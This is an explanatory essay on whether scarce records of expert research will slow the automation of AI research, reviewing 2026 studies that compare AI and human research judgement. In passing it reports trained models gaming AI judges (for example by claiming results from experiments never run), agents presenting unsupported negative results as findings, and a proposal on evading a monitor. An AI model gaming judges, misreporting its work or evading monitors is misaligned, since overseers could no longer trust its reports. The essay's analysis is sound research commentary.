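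The closest test of the reply's idea had a better result. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took machine-learning papers from 2024 and the earlier papers they cited. A strong model then described how someone could have got from the earlier work to the new idea, including which gaps they noticed and what they borrowed. The researchers trained smaller models on these accounts and measured how closely their proposals matched papers published in 2025. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 63.0 without this training, 65.1 after training on proposals alone, and 69.7 after training on proposals with step-by-step reasoning.

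Graduate students then compared 60 of the trained model's proposals with proposals derived from real papers. They preferred the model's in 25 cases and the real ones in 25, and called the other 10 a tie. The reasoning that produced these gains was invented, like the tidy story Medawar accused scientists of telling, but the model still seems to have learned something useful from it. The reasoning helped least with planning experiments, where practical knowledge that no paper contains matters most.

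### What journals decided

Scientific institutions have recorded judgements about research for decades through their decisions about what to publish. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, tested whether a model can learn from those decisions. They reduced published articles to short pitches containing only the research question and the theory behind it. The model had to predict which of four journal tiers had published each article, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

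Their most detailed test used 120 pitches in management research. For comparison, 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated the same pitches.

| Who judged the pitches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of 11 leading AI models | 31.1% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing | 40.3% |
| Experts' majority vote | 41.6% |
| 4-billion-parameter model trained on journal decisions | 59.2% |

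The small model had learned from 4,479 pitches labelled with the tier of journal that published them. Training took about an hour on one chip. Across eight social sciences, the best models' scores ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The leading models did badly partly because they rated pitches too highly, and six of the 11 put no management pitches in the lowest tier.

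The comparison with the experts is less fair than it looks. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and the majority vote covers only the 89 pitches without a tie. Editors also normally see a paper's methods and results, which the pitches left out. But the main difference is that the small model was trained on thousands of examples of exactly what it had to predict.

Training the model directly on labelled examples worked much better than training it by trial and error to argue for a verdict. This fits the earlier point that a model can learn tacit judgement from examples that come without explanations.

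### What experiments showed

For AI research, a record of which ideas worked is more useful than one of which ideas editors liked. After trying written reasoning, Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 directly on the outcomes of 6,000 pairs of ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety rules, taken from conference papers. They also gave it a program that searched older papers. On 1,585 new pairs, the model picked the idea that did better 77% of the time.

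The researchers then asked 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs. Groups of five decided each pair by majority vote, with each person spending about nine minutes per pair. The experts were right 48.9% of the time and the trained system 64.4%. Mathematically complicated ideas often misled the experts.

If experts are this bad at predicting results, a model that imitated their predictions perfectly would do no better than chance. Records of what happened would then be more useful than records of what good researchers thought would happen, which would undermine Kosoy's premise that a model needs competent researchers to imitate. The evidence is weak, since 45 pairs is a small sample and the experts were judging strangers' ideas from short summaries. A researcher probably predicts better on a project they have worked on for months.

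The best check used 35 new, unpublished ideas that researchers had already carried out, working an average of 103 hours on each. Of these, 33 had clearly done better or worse than an existing method, and the system predicted 21 of those results correctly (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

Small models can also learn to predict which of two research ideas will do better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) draws 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards of AI results. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outcomes reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. A version trained partly on GPT-5's reasoning to explain its choices reached 71.35%.

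AI companies have better training data than either group of researchers because they have records of their own experiments, including failures that would never appear in a paper. A company that has run 10,000 experiments could train a model to predict the result of the next one without asking researchers to explain anything.

### What published papers required

Goel and colleagues turned papers into rewards for research plans. One model read a paper and wrote down its authors' goal and a ten-item rubric. A second model, which saw only the goal, wrote plans. A frozen copy of the second model graded the plans using the rubric, which made grading easier than writing. The reward was the share of rubric items the plan satisfied, with a penalty for going over 750 words.

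The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way on 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers. For 100 new goals, experts preferred its plans to the untrained model's 70% of the time. Training on medical papers also improved plans for machine-learning research by 15%, so the model had learned something general about planning.

The experts found the trained model's plans more thorough but less practical. They judged its plan the more feasible of the two only 36% of the time, and the clearer 44% of the time. Nobody carried out the plans, so we don't know whether the trained model's would have led to better results.

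### Good research or accepted research

A model trained on journal decisions learns what journals accept. An excellent paper in an obscure journal counts as weak in its training data, and papers that every journal rejected are missing. Gong, Li and Zhou warn that their models may inherit journals' known preference for small advances over new directions. Tastes also change, and a model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent management pitches, compared with 58.3% for one trained on newer decisions.

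Rubrics drawn from papers have a similar bias. One of the goals Goel and colleagues used was to improve the instructions that AI systems read when they use software tools. The rubric required a plan to compare successive versions of the instructions to decide when to stop revising, presumably because the original paper did so. A plan with a better stopping rule would lose the point. The reward therefore favours plans that resemble successful papers, which probably improves a beginner's plans but could hold back somebody with a better idea.

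Experimental results are a better guide to whether an idea works, but they have biases too. Papers usually compare a new method with older ones, and the authors may have tuned the new one more carefully. A win on a benchmark also doesn't show that the question was important.

A company could avoid relying on institutions by asking its best researchers to rate ideas. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, which would take about 33 hours per person at a minute per idea. A model trained on one researcher's ratings predicted which of two new ideas that researcher would prefer with 77% to 80% accuracy. A model trained on the other researcher's ratings predicted the first researcher's preferences with about 75% accuracy, so these two researchers' tastes had much in common.

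The ratings then served as rewards for training a small model to propose ideas. One of the two researchers preferred its ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons and the other in 17 of 30, which is only slightly better than chance. Rating an idea takes much less time than demonstrating how to come up with one, but a model trained this way can only learn its raters' preferences, including the mistaken ones.

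### When results are slow, costly or impossible to check

DeepSeek could use 5.3 million attempts because a program can check a competition answer almost instantly. If each attempt were a research idea that took a person 103 hours to test, testing them all would take about 550 million hours, or more than 13 years of work for all 20,900 researchers and engineers that Zeki counted. AI agents can do most of that labour, but each experiment still needs computing power. Running 5.3 million experiments would cost $530 million if each cost $100, and $53 billion if each cost $10,000.

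Companies can reduce the cost by having the AI practise on small models, where an experiment may take minutes. It could learn a lot about debugging and experimental design this way, but its lessons about which ideas work may not carry over to large models, because some methods help only small ones. A predictor like Wen and colleagues' could also reduce the number of experiments by discarding weak ideas in advance, though at 64% accuracy it would discard many good ones too.

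When no program can check a result, a company has to use another model as the judge, and the model being trained tends to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the model's own grades for its plans kept rising, but after about 120 steps, grades from a stronger model no longer kept pace and the plans accumulated unnecessary detail. Gu, Lin and colleagues warn that a model can earn high marks from a judge of research ideas by polishing its wording, repackaging old work or claiming results from experiments it never ran. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use learned judges for reasoning tasks. It had no alternative for general requests, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage.

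Amplification depends on the same check. Fifty copies can improve a plan only if they can recognise a better one. If they all wrongly treat a certain control experiment as unnecessary, a longer discussion will repeat the mistake with more confidence, and training on that discussion will pass the mistake on.

Decisions about the largest training runs are the hardest to learn without demonstrations. DeepSeek's method needs 16 attempts at the same question, and no company will train its biggest model 16 times to find out which plan was best. There are too few past runs to train a good predictor, and most of them have never been peer reviewed because companies keep the details secret. Hardly anybody has made these decisions, so the substitutes for imitation have too few results to learn from, just as imitation has too few examples.

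## Tests of AI research judgement against human experts

If a model could learn research only from scarce records of competent researchers' work, AI should still be well behind people at research judgement. Several groups tested this prediction in 2026 and found that AI has overtaken experts at choosing experiments when someone else supplies the problem and a score to improve. AI seems to lag at deciding which research is worth doing, but this is harder to establish because experts often disagree about it.

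*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. For example, a researcher might choose to study why large training runs become unstable, repeat a run at half the learning rate, and then decide whether a slightly smoother curve means anything. *TastyBench*, an earlier test (December 2025), points out that taste matters especially for AI research because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same computing power.

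### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, built eight tasks in AI research. The model under test decides which experiments to run and describes them in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

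Jaffe and Sherburn keep the real tasks secret so they stay out of training data, but they published an example they didn't use. The researcher has to select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection and is scored on its prediction error, with every language weighted equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. An equal share for each language would be about 55 million tokens, so the Zulu pages would have to appear more than four times each. A researcher with good taste would have a sense of whether to test repetition, filtering or something else first.

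Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and budgets but no AI help in choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much chip time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

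$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{expert's chip time}}{\text{model's chip time}}$$

The expert and the model rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, and the model passes 1 after 20 hours. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead finishes with 0.8 after 40 hours, and the expert passed 0.8 after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

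Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ greatly between them. Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the best experts. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123.

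The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. But their final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break in the trend. These scores are on a scale where a deliberately weak solution is 0 and the expert's result is 1.

Both trends can be true because progress slows down towards the end of an attempt. Suppose each doubling of chip time adds 0.05 to the score by then. A model that stays 0.05 ahead of the expert will reach the expert's final score in half the chip time, which gives it a multiplier of 2. A lead of 0.10 gives a multiplier of 4. So a modest improvement in score can produce a large gain in efficiency. That gain is real, and valuable to a company that is short of chips, but a multiplier of 2 doesn't mean that the model's solution is twice as good as the expert's.

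Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had already objected to tests that ask an agent to improve a fixed measure. An agent can't choose its hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle a question, by trying to raise a score. Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this. They deliberately made their tasks easy to check, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the models never choose the problem.

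They also asked an AI judge how original the solutions were. It found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' official submissions or in any of the experts' submissions. It classed 72% of the experts' submissions as combinations of published methods. The tasks may not require invention, so the test can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing.

In TasteVal, a model can try something, see the score and try again. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested whether models choose well before they see any results. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments for each, once as a single agent and once as a team. They forecast whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five. Other agents then tried to run all of them.

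AI judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way that wasn't obvious. A model's top choice was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. But always picking the experiment that the model wrote first worked about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15). Models tend to write down their most obvious idea first, and the judges liked obvious ideas.

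The forecasts were more accurate than assuming the usual success rate. However, a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five descriptions, forecast about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments. No human researchers took part, so the study can't show whether people would choose better. The results suggest that much of the models' success in TasteVal may depend on seeing scores while they work.

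### Interpreting results

Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Skipping these repeats is risky when an agent tries many ideas. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of ten useless changes will look about 0.015 better than average by luck.

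Experts also usually changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs together and rarely gave up on an idea partway through unless the code was broken. These observations come from reading transcripts, so they are less precise than the main scores, but an experienced researcher could easily write these habits into a rubric.

Models are getting better at predicting experimental results. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier scores from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the next score. The best models' error is now about halfway between the error from guessing that the last score will repeat and the smallest error that random variation allows. This study, too, did not compare the models with humans.

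### Judging other people's proposals

Choosing a problem is harder to test, because a researcher may not learn for years whether a problem was worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses experts' preferences instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, such as a study of whether an AI could use small delays in a monitoring system to work out how to evade it. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. The model being tested has to say which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

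At first, the researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs of proposals, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues therefore had them discuss their disagreements in twos and revise their scores. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Among judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after it. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs where a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these preferences.

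A simple model shows why they had to do this. Suppose that one proposal in every pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability $q$. Two researchers then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Agreement of 53% implies that $q$ is about 0.62. A model with perfect judgement would therefore match a researcher's preference only 62% of the time, and distinguishing it from a mediocre model would take a huge number of pairs. Agreement of 77% implies that $q$ is about 0.87, which makes it much easier to tell good judgement from bad.

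The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. On the same assumptions, it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time, compared with 87% for a researcher. Most other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than chance. The test had only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Some of this gap arises because the models dwelt on how well each proposal answered the question Opus 4.6 had been given when writing it, although both they and the researchers had instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

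The researchers also disagreed for mundane reasons. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But in 23% they had different expectations about what would happen, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. An experiment could settle some of the disagreements about what would happen, but not those about how to weigh these criteria.

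One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and thought that neither people nor models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The 77% therefore measures agreement between researchers' quick impressions of proposals that differ clearly in quality. These impressions differ from the judgements researchers make about their own field after months of work.

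### Coming up with research ideas

Judging a proposal is easier than writing one. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research. It then compared these with the papers that researchers published in 2026. Papers by different researchers rarely overlap much, so the study used the 2026 papers' similarity to each other as the human level. The AI proposals' similarity to those papers was about 26% of the human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas.

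The agents' proposals usually came closer to the papers' problems than to their solutions. For example, some language models load parts of themselves only when needed, which takes time. In one 2026 paper, researchers retrained the model to keep using the parts it had just loaded. An agent addressing the same problem proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which parts it would need next. The gap remained even when the agents wrote up to 17 times as many proposals.

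Similarity to what researchers did next is a questionable measure of taste, because a proposal that nobody else pursued could be better than the ones researchers did pursue. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received by far the worst reviews.

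| Average rating out of 100 | 2026 papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 |

The proposals that resembled no 2026 paper had the lowest expected success, so few of them look like missed opportunities. But the comparison favours the humans, because researchers had already carried out the papers' ideas, and most ideas that failed would have gone unpublished. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from an AI, so they were not really judging blind. Most of the six models were small or mid-range, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The best-reviewed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, came within three points of the papers overall, although it still trailed them on expected success.

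*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found a related weakness across a range of models and sciences. The models' ideas were less varied than people's and relied heavily on combining existing work.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) assessed the choice of a question separately from the design of a study. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of published papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. The graders were other AI models and PhD candidates who didn't know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

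GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but designs from nearly every model released since January 2026 usually won. Newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which some accident of law or history affects one group but not a similar one. Their questions still mostly lost to Snyder's. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for this kind of design have risen since, so beating the designs in those papers is less impressive than beating what Snyder would propose today.

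The result about questions is also shaky because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that in political science the quality of a question may not be well defined, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. If so, a model can't learn to ask better questions from examples of good ones, because people don't agree on which questions are good.

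### Whole projects

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project after someone else chose the problem. They took the main research questions from two papers that were under review at NeurIPS and not yet public. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit and further credit for chips to find an answer and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

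The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to the ones the authors had taken. But they tested those directions on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings, though the tests were too weak to support them. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

The agents also consulted AI reviewers, which identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. So the agents, or at least their review tool, could detect that the work was poor, but the agents didn't use the criticism to make a better plan.

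Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Owen (2026) also answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, citing early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's own test. Companies seem to have been cautious too. According to Kanke, METR examined how four leading AI companies used agents in February and March 2026 and found no evidence that any relied on them to set research agendas or budgets.

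### Feedback or a clear standard

These findings suggest that models do well when they can use results to check their progress, and badly when only expert judgement defines success. Individual models show this pattern too, so differences in which models each group tested don't fully explain it. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, close to the best experts, but wrote both of the rejected papers. Opus 5 was slightly ahead of the best experts on four of the TasteVal tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12, but did no better than chance at judging safety proposals. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also report, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, that their agents outperformed human researchers on an open alignment problem whose results a program could score.

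The tests differ in many other ways, though, including subject, length and how much the agent had to do alone. Jaffe and Sherburn came closest to a controlled comparison. On four tasks, they hid the scoring method and all the scores from the model and told it only that a score existed. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts the models were compared with had seen their scores, and would presumably have done worse without them too. Feedback probably matters a lot, but the experiment doesn't show that models depend on it more than people do.

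Both models almost always built their own test to replace the missing one. Opus 5 often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that part often predicted the hidden score poorly. Making a good substitute for a missing measure is a research skill, and Opus 5, the newer model, was better at it.

The study designs in political science don't fit the pattern. The models got no feedback from results, and people and AI graders judged which design was better, yet the models won. Experts can explain what makes a design convincing, which sets this task apart from choosing a question. Textbooks describe natural experiments and list the ways they go wrong. It may therefore be more accurate to say that models do well when somebody can state what counts as success, in a program or in words.

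Even this doesn't explain everything. Machine-learning researchers can certainly explain why tiny artificial datasets are a poor test of a hypothesis, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study used them anyway. The agents' failures look more like trouble applying known standards over a long project than ignorance of them.

Tests that rely on expert judgement also share the weakness that experts may be wrong. Kanke cites earlier experiments in which experts rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out. In the study by Wen, Si and colleagues, experts did no better than chance at predicting which of two AI research ideas would work. When a model and researchers rate a proposal differently, the model's judgement may be worse or only different. To find out, someone would have to fund the rejected proposals as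 well as the preferred ones.

### Whether more demonstrations would help

TasteVal appears to count against Kosoy's third premise, that a model needs records of competent AI researchers to imitate one. Public records of how researchers choose experiments are scarce, yet Opus 5.5 chooses them more efficiently than 24 people who do it professionally. Jaffe and Sherburn think that AI companies may not be training for this skill directly, and that it may be improving as a by-product of general progress.

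The weaker results fit Kosoy's argument better, since researchers seldom write down the skills that models lack, such as knowing when to abandon a direction and which questions are worth asking. But a shortage of demonstrations is only one possible explanation. A program also can't check these skills, so companies can't easily train them by trial and error. And the companies may not have tried very hard. The small model that Gong, Li and Zhou trained on journals' decisions easily beat leading models that had no such training, which suggests that a low score from a general-purpose model is weak evidence of what a company could achieve if it tried.

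The models may already have some of the missing taste. Fable 5's agreement with safety researchers rose from 48% to 60% when it thought for longer. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments, and it began to write down numerical predictions and rules for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, although the interval includes zero. Neither change involved new data. However, no other model in TASTE improved reliably with more thinking.

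Showing models examples of researchers' preferences in TASTE helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to look for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. This is weak evidence against the value of demonstrations, because a few dozen preferences without explanations are very different from the records Kosoy had in mind.

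As with OpenAI's results in mathematics, it is hard to draw a firmer conclusion mainly because outsiders can't inspect the training data. Opus 5.5 may have learned to choose experiments from Anthropic's own code histories and its researchers' corrections to AI agents, from millions of automatically scored attempts at small machine-learning tasks, or from both. Its TasteVal scores would look the same in each case, so they could show how useful expert records are to a company that owns them, or that a company can do without such records.

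Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training one copy of an open model on records of expert decisions and another on scored practice tasks, using the same amount of computing power, then testing both on TasteVal and TASTE. If the records improved only the choice between proposals, expert demonstrations would matter mainly for choosing problems. Gong, Gu and colleagues came closest to this experiment when they trained a model on decisions from public code, but they didn't run the experiments that the model proposed.

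## How long scarce data could delay automated research

If AI companies need more records of expert research, they can collect them while they improve training methods and build data centres. Scarce data delays automated research only if collecting it takes longer than the rest of the work.

### When collection causes a delay

Suppose everything else will take $R$ months, collecting the data takes $C$ months, and a company starts collecting $s$ months from now. Then

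$$\text{delay} = \max(0,\; s + C - R)$$

Data can be essential and slow to collect without delaying automation. If collection takes 18 months and everything else takes 24, a company that starts collecting now has the data six months before it needs it. Waiting six months to start would also cause no delay, but waiting 12 would delay automation by six months.

Data collection is more likely to delay automated research when the other work speeds up. If AI tools cut that work from 24 months to 14 and collection still takes 18, even a company that starts collecting today would have to wait four more months for data after finishing everything else. Some kinds of collection can't go faster, such as recording a six-month project from start to finish.

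A company also doesn't know in advance how long collection will take. If it needs the data in 24 months and collection is equally likely to take 12 months or 30, the average is 21 months, which is soon enough. But the expected delay is three months, because there is a 50% chance of finishing six months late, and finishing a year early wouldn't make automated research arrive any sooner.

The company may also learn what data is missing only after training on what it has. For example, it might record researchers' screens for six months, spend two months training and testing a model, and then discover that it also needed the researchers' reasons for what they did. Three of these eight-month rounds fit exactly into 24 months, and a fourth would cause an eight-month delay. The company could avoid extra rounds at little expense by recording several things at once, even if some prove useless.

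AI can speed up data collection when the missing data consists of practice environments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments, far more than one person could have built. These environments help with skills that a program can check, but data for some other skills has always been scarcer.

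### A few years or several decades

The longest estimate comes from the 2025 LessWrong post on long-form data, which put the delay at a few years to several decades. The post used a simulation to calculate the delay from rough answers to several open questions. These include how many long records a model needs, whether companies can assemble them from existing files, how good the records must be, and whether even longer projects would need new records.

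Changing only the number of records can produce almost the whole range of possible delays. *AI 2027* assumed that companies would pay 20,000 employees to record themselves doing long tasks. If each employee finished two 1,000-hour projects a year, together they would record 40,000 projects a year.

| Projects a model needs | Time to record them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 months |
| 100,000 | 2.5 years |
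| 1,000,000 | 25 years |

The smallest number is typical of fine-tuning, and the largest is closer to the scale of pre-training. The author left open which was nearer the truth. Since then, AI's time horizon has risen from about one hour to 12 while public records of long projects have stayed rare, so the bottom row looks unlikely.

None of these times is itself a delay. If everything else takes two years, then 2.5 years of recording delays automation by six months.

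Companies would have a shorter wait if they could reconstruct old projects from existing files. The author wondered whether companies keep good enough records to do this, and whether someone would have to annotate them afterwards. Gong and colleagues have since reconstructed hundreds of projects from public code, although without the researchers' reasons. A company that could recover 1,000 of its own projects this way could skip the six months in the top row.

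The author worried that training a model on failed projects would lower its quality, since a fifth of new businesses fail in their first year. If a company had to discard half of its recordings, collection would take twice as long. But published papers leave out failed projects, so labelling recordings of them as failures would probably be better than discarding them.

Money helps least if each advance needs longer records than the last. If a model needed records of whole ten-year careers, hiring ten times as many people wouldn't produce a ten-year record any sooner. The author suggested that the records needed might keep getting longer, but also that AI-made data might be easier to produce by then. Decades of delay are plausible only if the records do keep getting longer, or if models need records of roughly a million projects.

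### After AI matches human researchers

Forethought thinks missing data might significantly delay the automation of AI research if skills learned by trial and error continue to transfer poorly to new tasks, but it doesn't estimate how long the delay would be.

AI-human parity depends on total progress, so a company could reach it with AIs that are still poor at the skills with the least data, such as planning its largest training run. In practice, people would keep doing those parts of the work. Forethought expects that without people, AIs would get by through constant checking and a lot of extra thinking, and would make up the lost progress on other tasks.

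Forethought's more detailed argument is about the acceleration after parity, when AIs do much of the work of improving AI. Forethought expects data to slow that acceleration in two ways.

Good data becomes harder to make once it has to be better than the best people's work, a level Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. A skilled undergraduate's demonstration of how to design an experiment is below the ceiling, and a leading expert's is roughly at it. Up to that level, a company can filter out bad text, pay experts, or build training environments from software that people have already written. Above it, nobody can demonstrate the skill, so AIs must use scarce computing power to work out something better than any example they have seen. Forethought thinks they can, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. People already build environments for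 tasks they couldn't do themselves.

The other is that new techniques arrive with almost nothing written about them. Today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs as well as the original paper. If AIs invent a replacement, that material would become less useful, and they could fall below human level at research on their own invention. Adding a paper about it to the training data wouldn't help much, since models learn poorly from a few examples. The AIs would have to write a large and varied body of material showing the technique in use. Forethought calls this extra work a "paradigm tax". A company could avoid it by keeping the old technique, but it would miss the improvement.

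Forethought claims that both effects slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the slowdown, these steps take six months and one and a half months. Each step takes 50% longer, but the second is still four times as fast as the first.

The arithmetic is right if the handicap is the same at every step. Suppose each step takes a fraction $q$ of the time of the one before, and the handicap multiplies the first step by $c$ and then grows by a factor $g$ at each later step. Step $k$ takes

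$$T_k = c\,T\,(qg)^{k-1}$$

where $T$ is the time the first step would have taken without the handicap. Progress accelerates as long as $qg$ is below 1. Forethought assumes that $g$ is 1, so $c$ changes the total time but not whether progress accelerates. In its example $q$ is a quarter, and the handicap would have to more than quadruple at each step to stop the acceleration. But if each step would have taken 90% as long as the last, a handicap that grew by 12% per step would be enough. The claim is therefore fairly safe if the acceleration would have been violent, and much less safe if it would have been gentle.

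The handicap from scarce data might grow. To produce data above human level, AIs have to recognise which of their attempts are better, and for research decisions this can require an experiment. If each generation needs larger experiments to show a difference, making good data will take a growing share of the available computing power, which hardly increases in this phase as Forethought defines it. The handicap might also shrink, because better AIs should find ways to learn from fewer examples.

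Forethought describes a case where the ceiling would help progress. If data has been getting gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human level, that difficulty has already slowed past progress. Once AIs passed the ceiling, the difficulty would stop growing, and progress would speed up more than the past trend suggests. Forethought thinks this case is less likely, because extracting skill that people already have is a different kind of task from creating it.

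A fixed delay would affect progress differently from a percentage increase in the length of each step. Suppose that every new technique requires one month to generate material and train on it, however capable the AIs are. Steps of 4, 1 and 0.25 months would become 5, 2 and 1.25 months. Each step is still shorter than the last, so progress accelerates, but no step can take less than a month. Ten steps would take about 15 months instead of just over five. Faster AIs would probably write the material faster too, so a fixed month is a pessimistic assumption, but training runs do take time.

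Forethought's summary describes the problem posed by new techniques as returning with each paradigm, but in its main argument the problem disappears for good once AIs can learn from as few examples as people do. One reader objected that AIs may need this ability before any real acceleration can start, since good judgement about a changing field requires learning quickly from little experience. If so, poor sample efficiency would postpone the acceleration rather than slow it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, AIs that learn inefficiently start the acceleration early in 2027 and solve the problem themselves by the end of the year.

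Forethought would be surprised if the two effects more than doubled the length of the acceleration, though this is a judgement rather than a modelled or measured result. Doubling would add five months to an acceleration that would otherwise take five months, and three years to one that would otherwise take three years.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a data shortage. Some improvements in training methods work only when a company uses more computing power and more data. Forethought says that if progress depends heavily on such improvements, it may not accelerate at all, but it classes this as a limit on computing power. Someone who classed it as a data problem would reach a more pessimistic conclusion about data from the same facts.

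### What researchers expect

AI researchers mention computing power as a limit more often than data. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. But one scientist at a leading AI company saw no limit to self-improvement except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

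These counts are a rough guide. Field and colleagues asked open questions about constraints, so a researcher who didn't mention data may still think it important. The 25 people who agreed to take part, out of 182 invited, also aren't a random sample.

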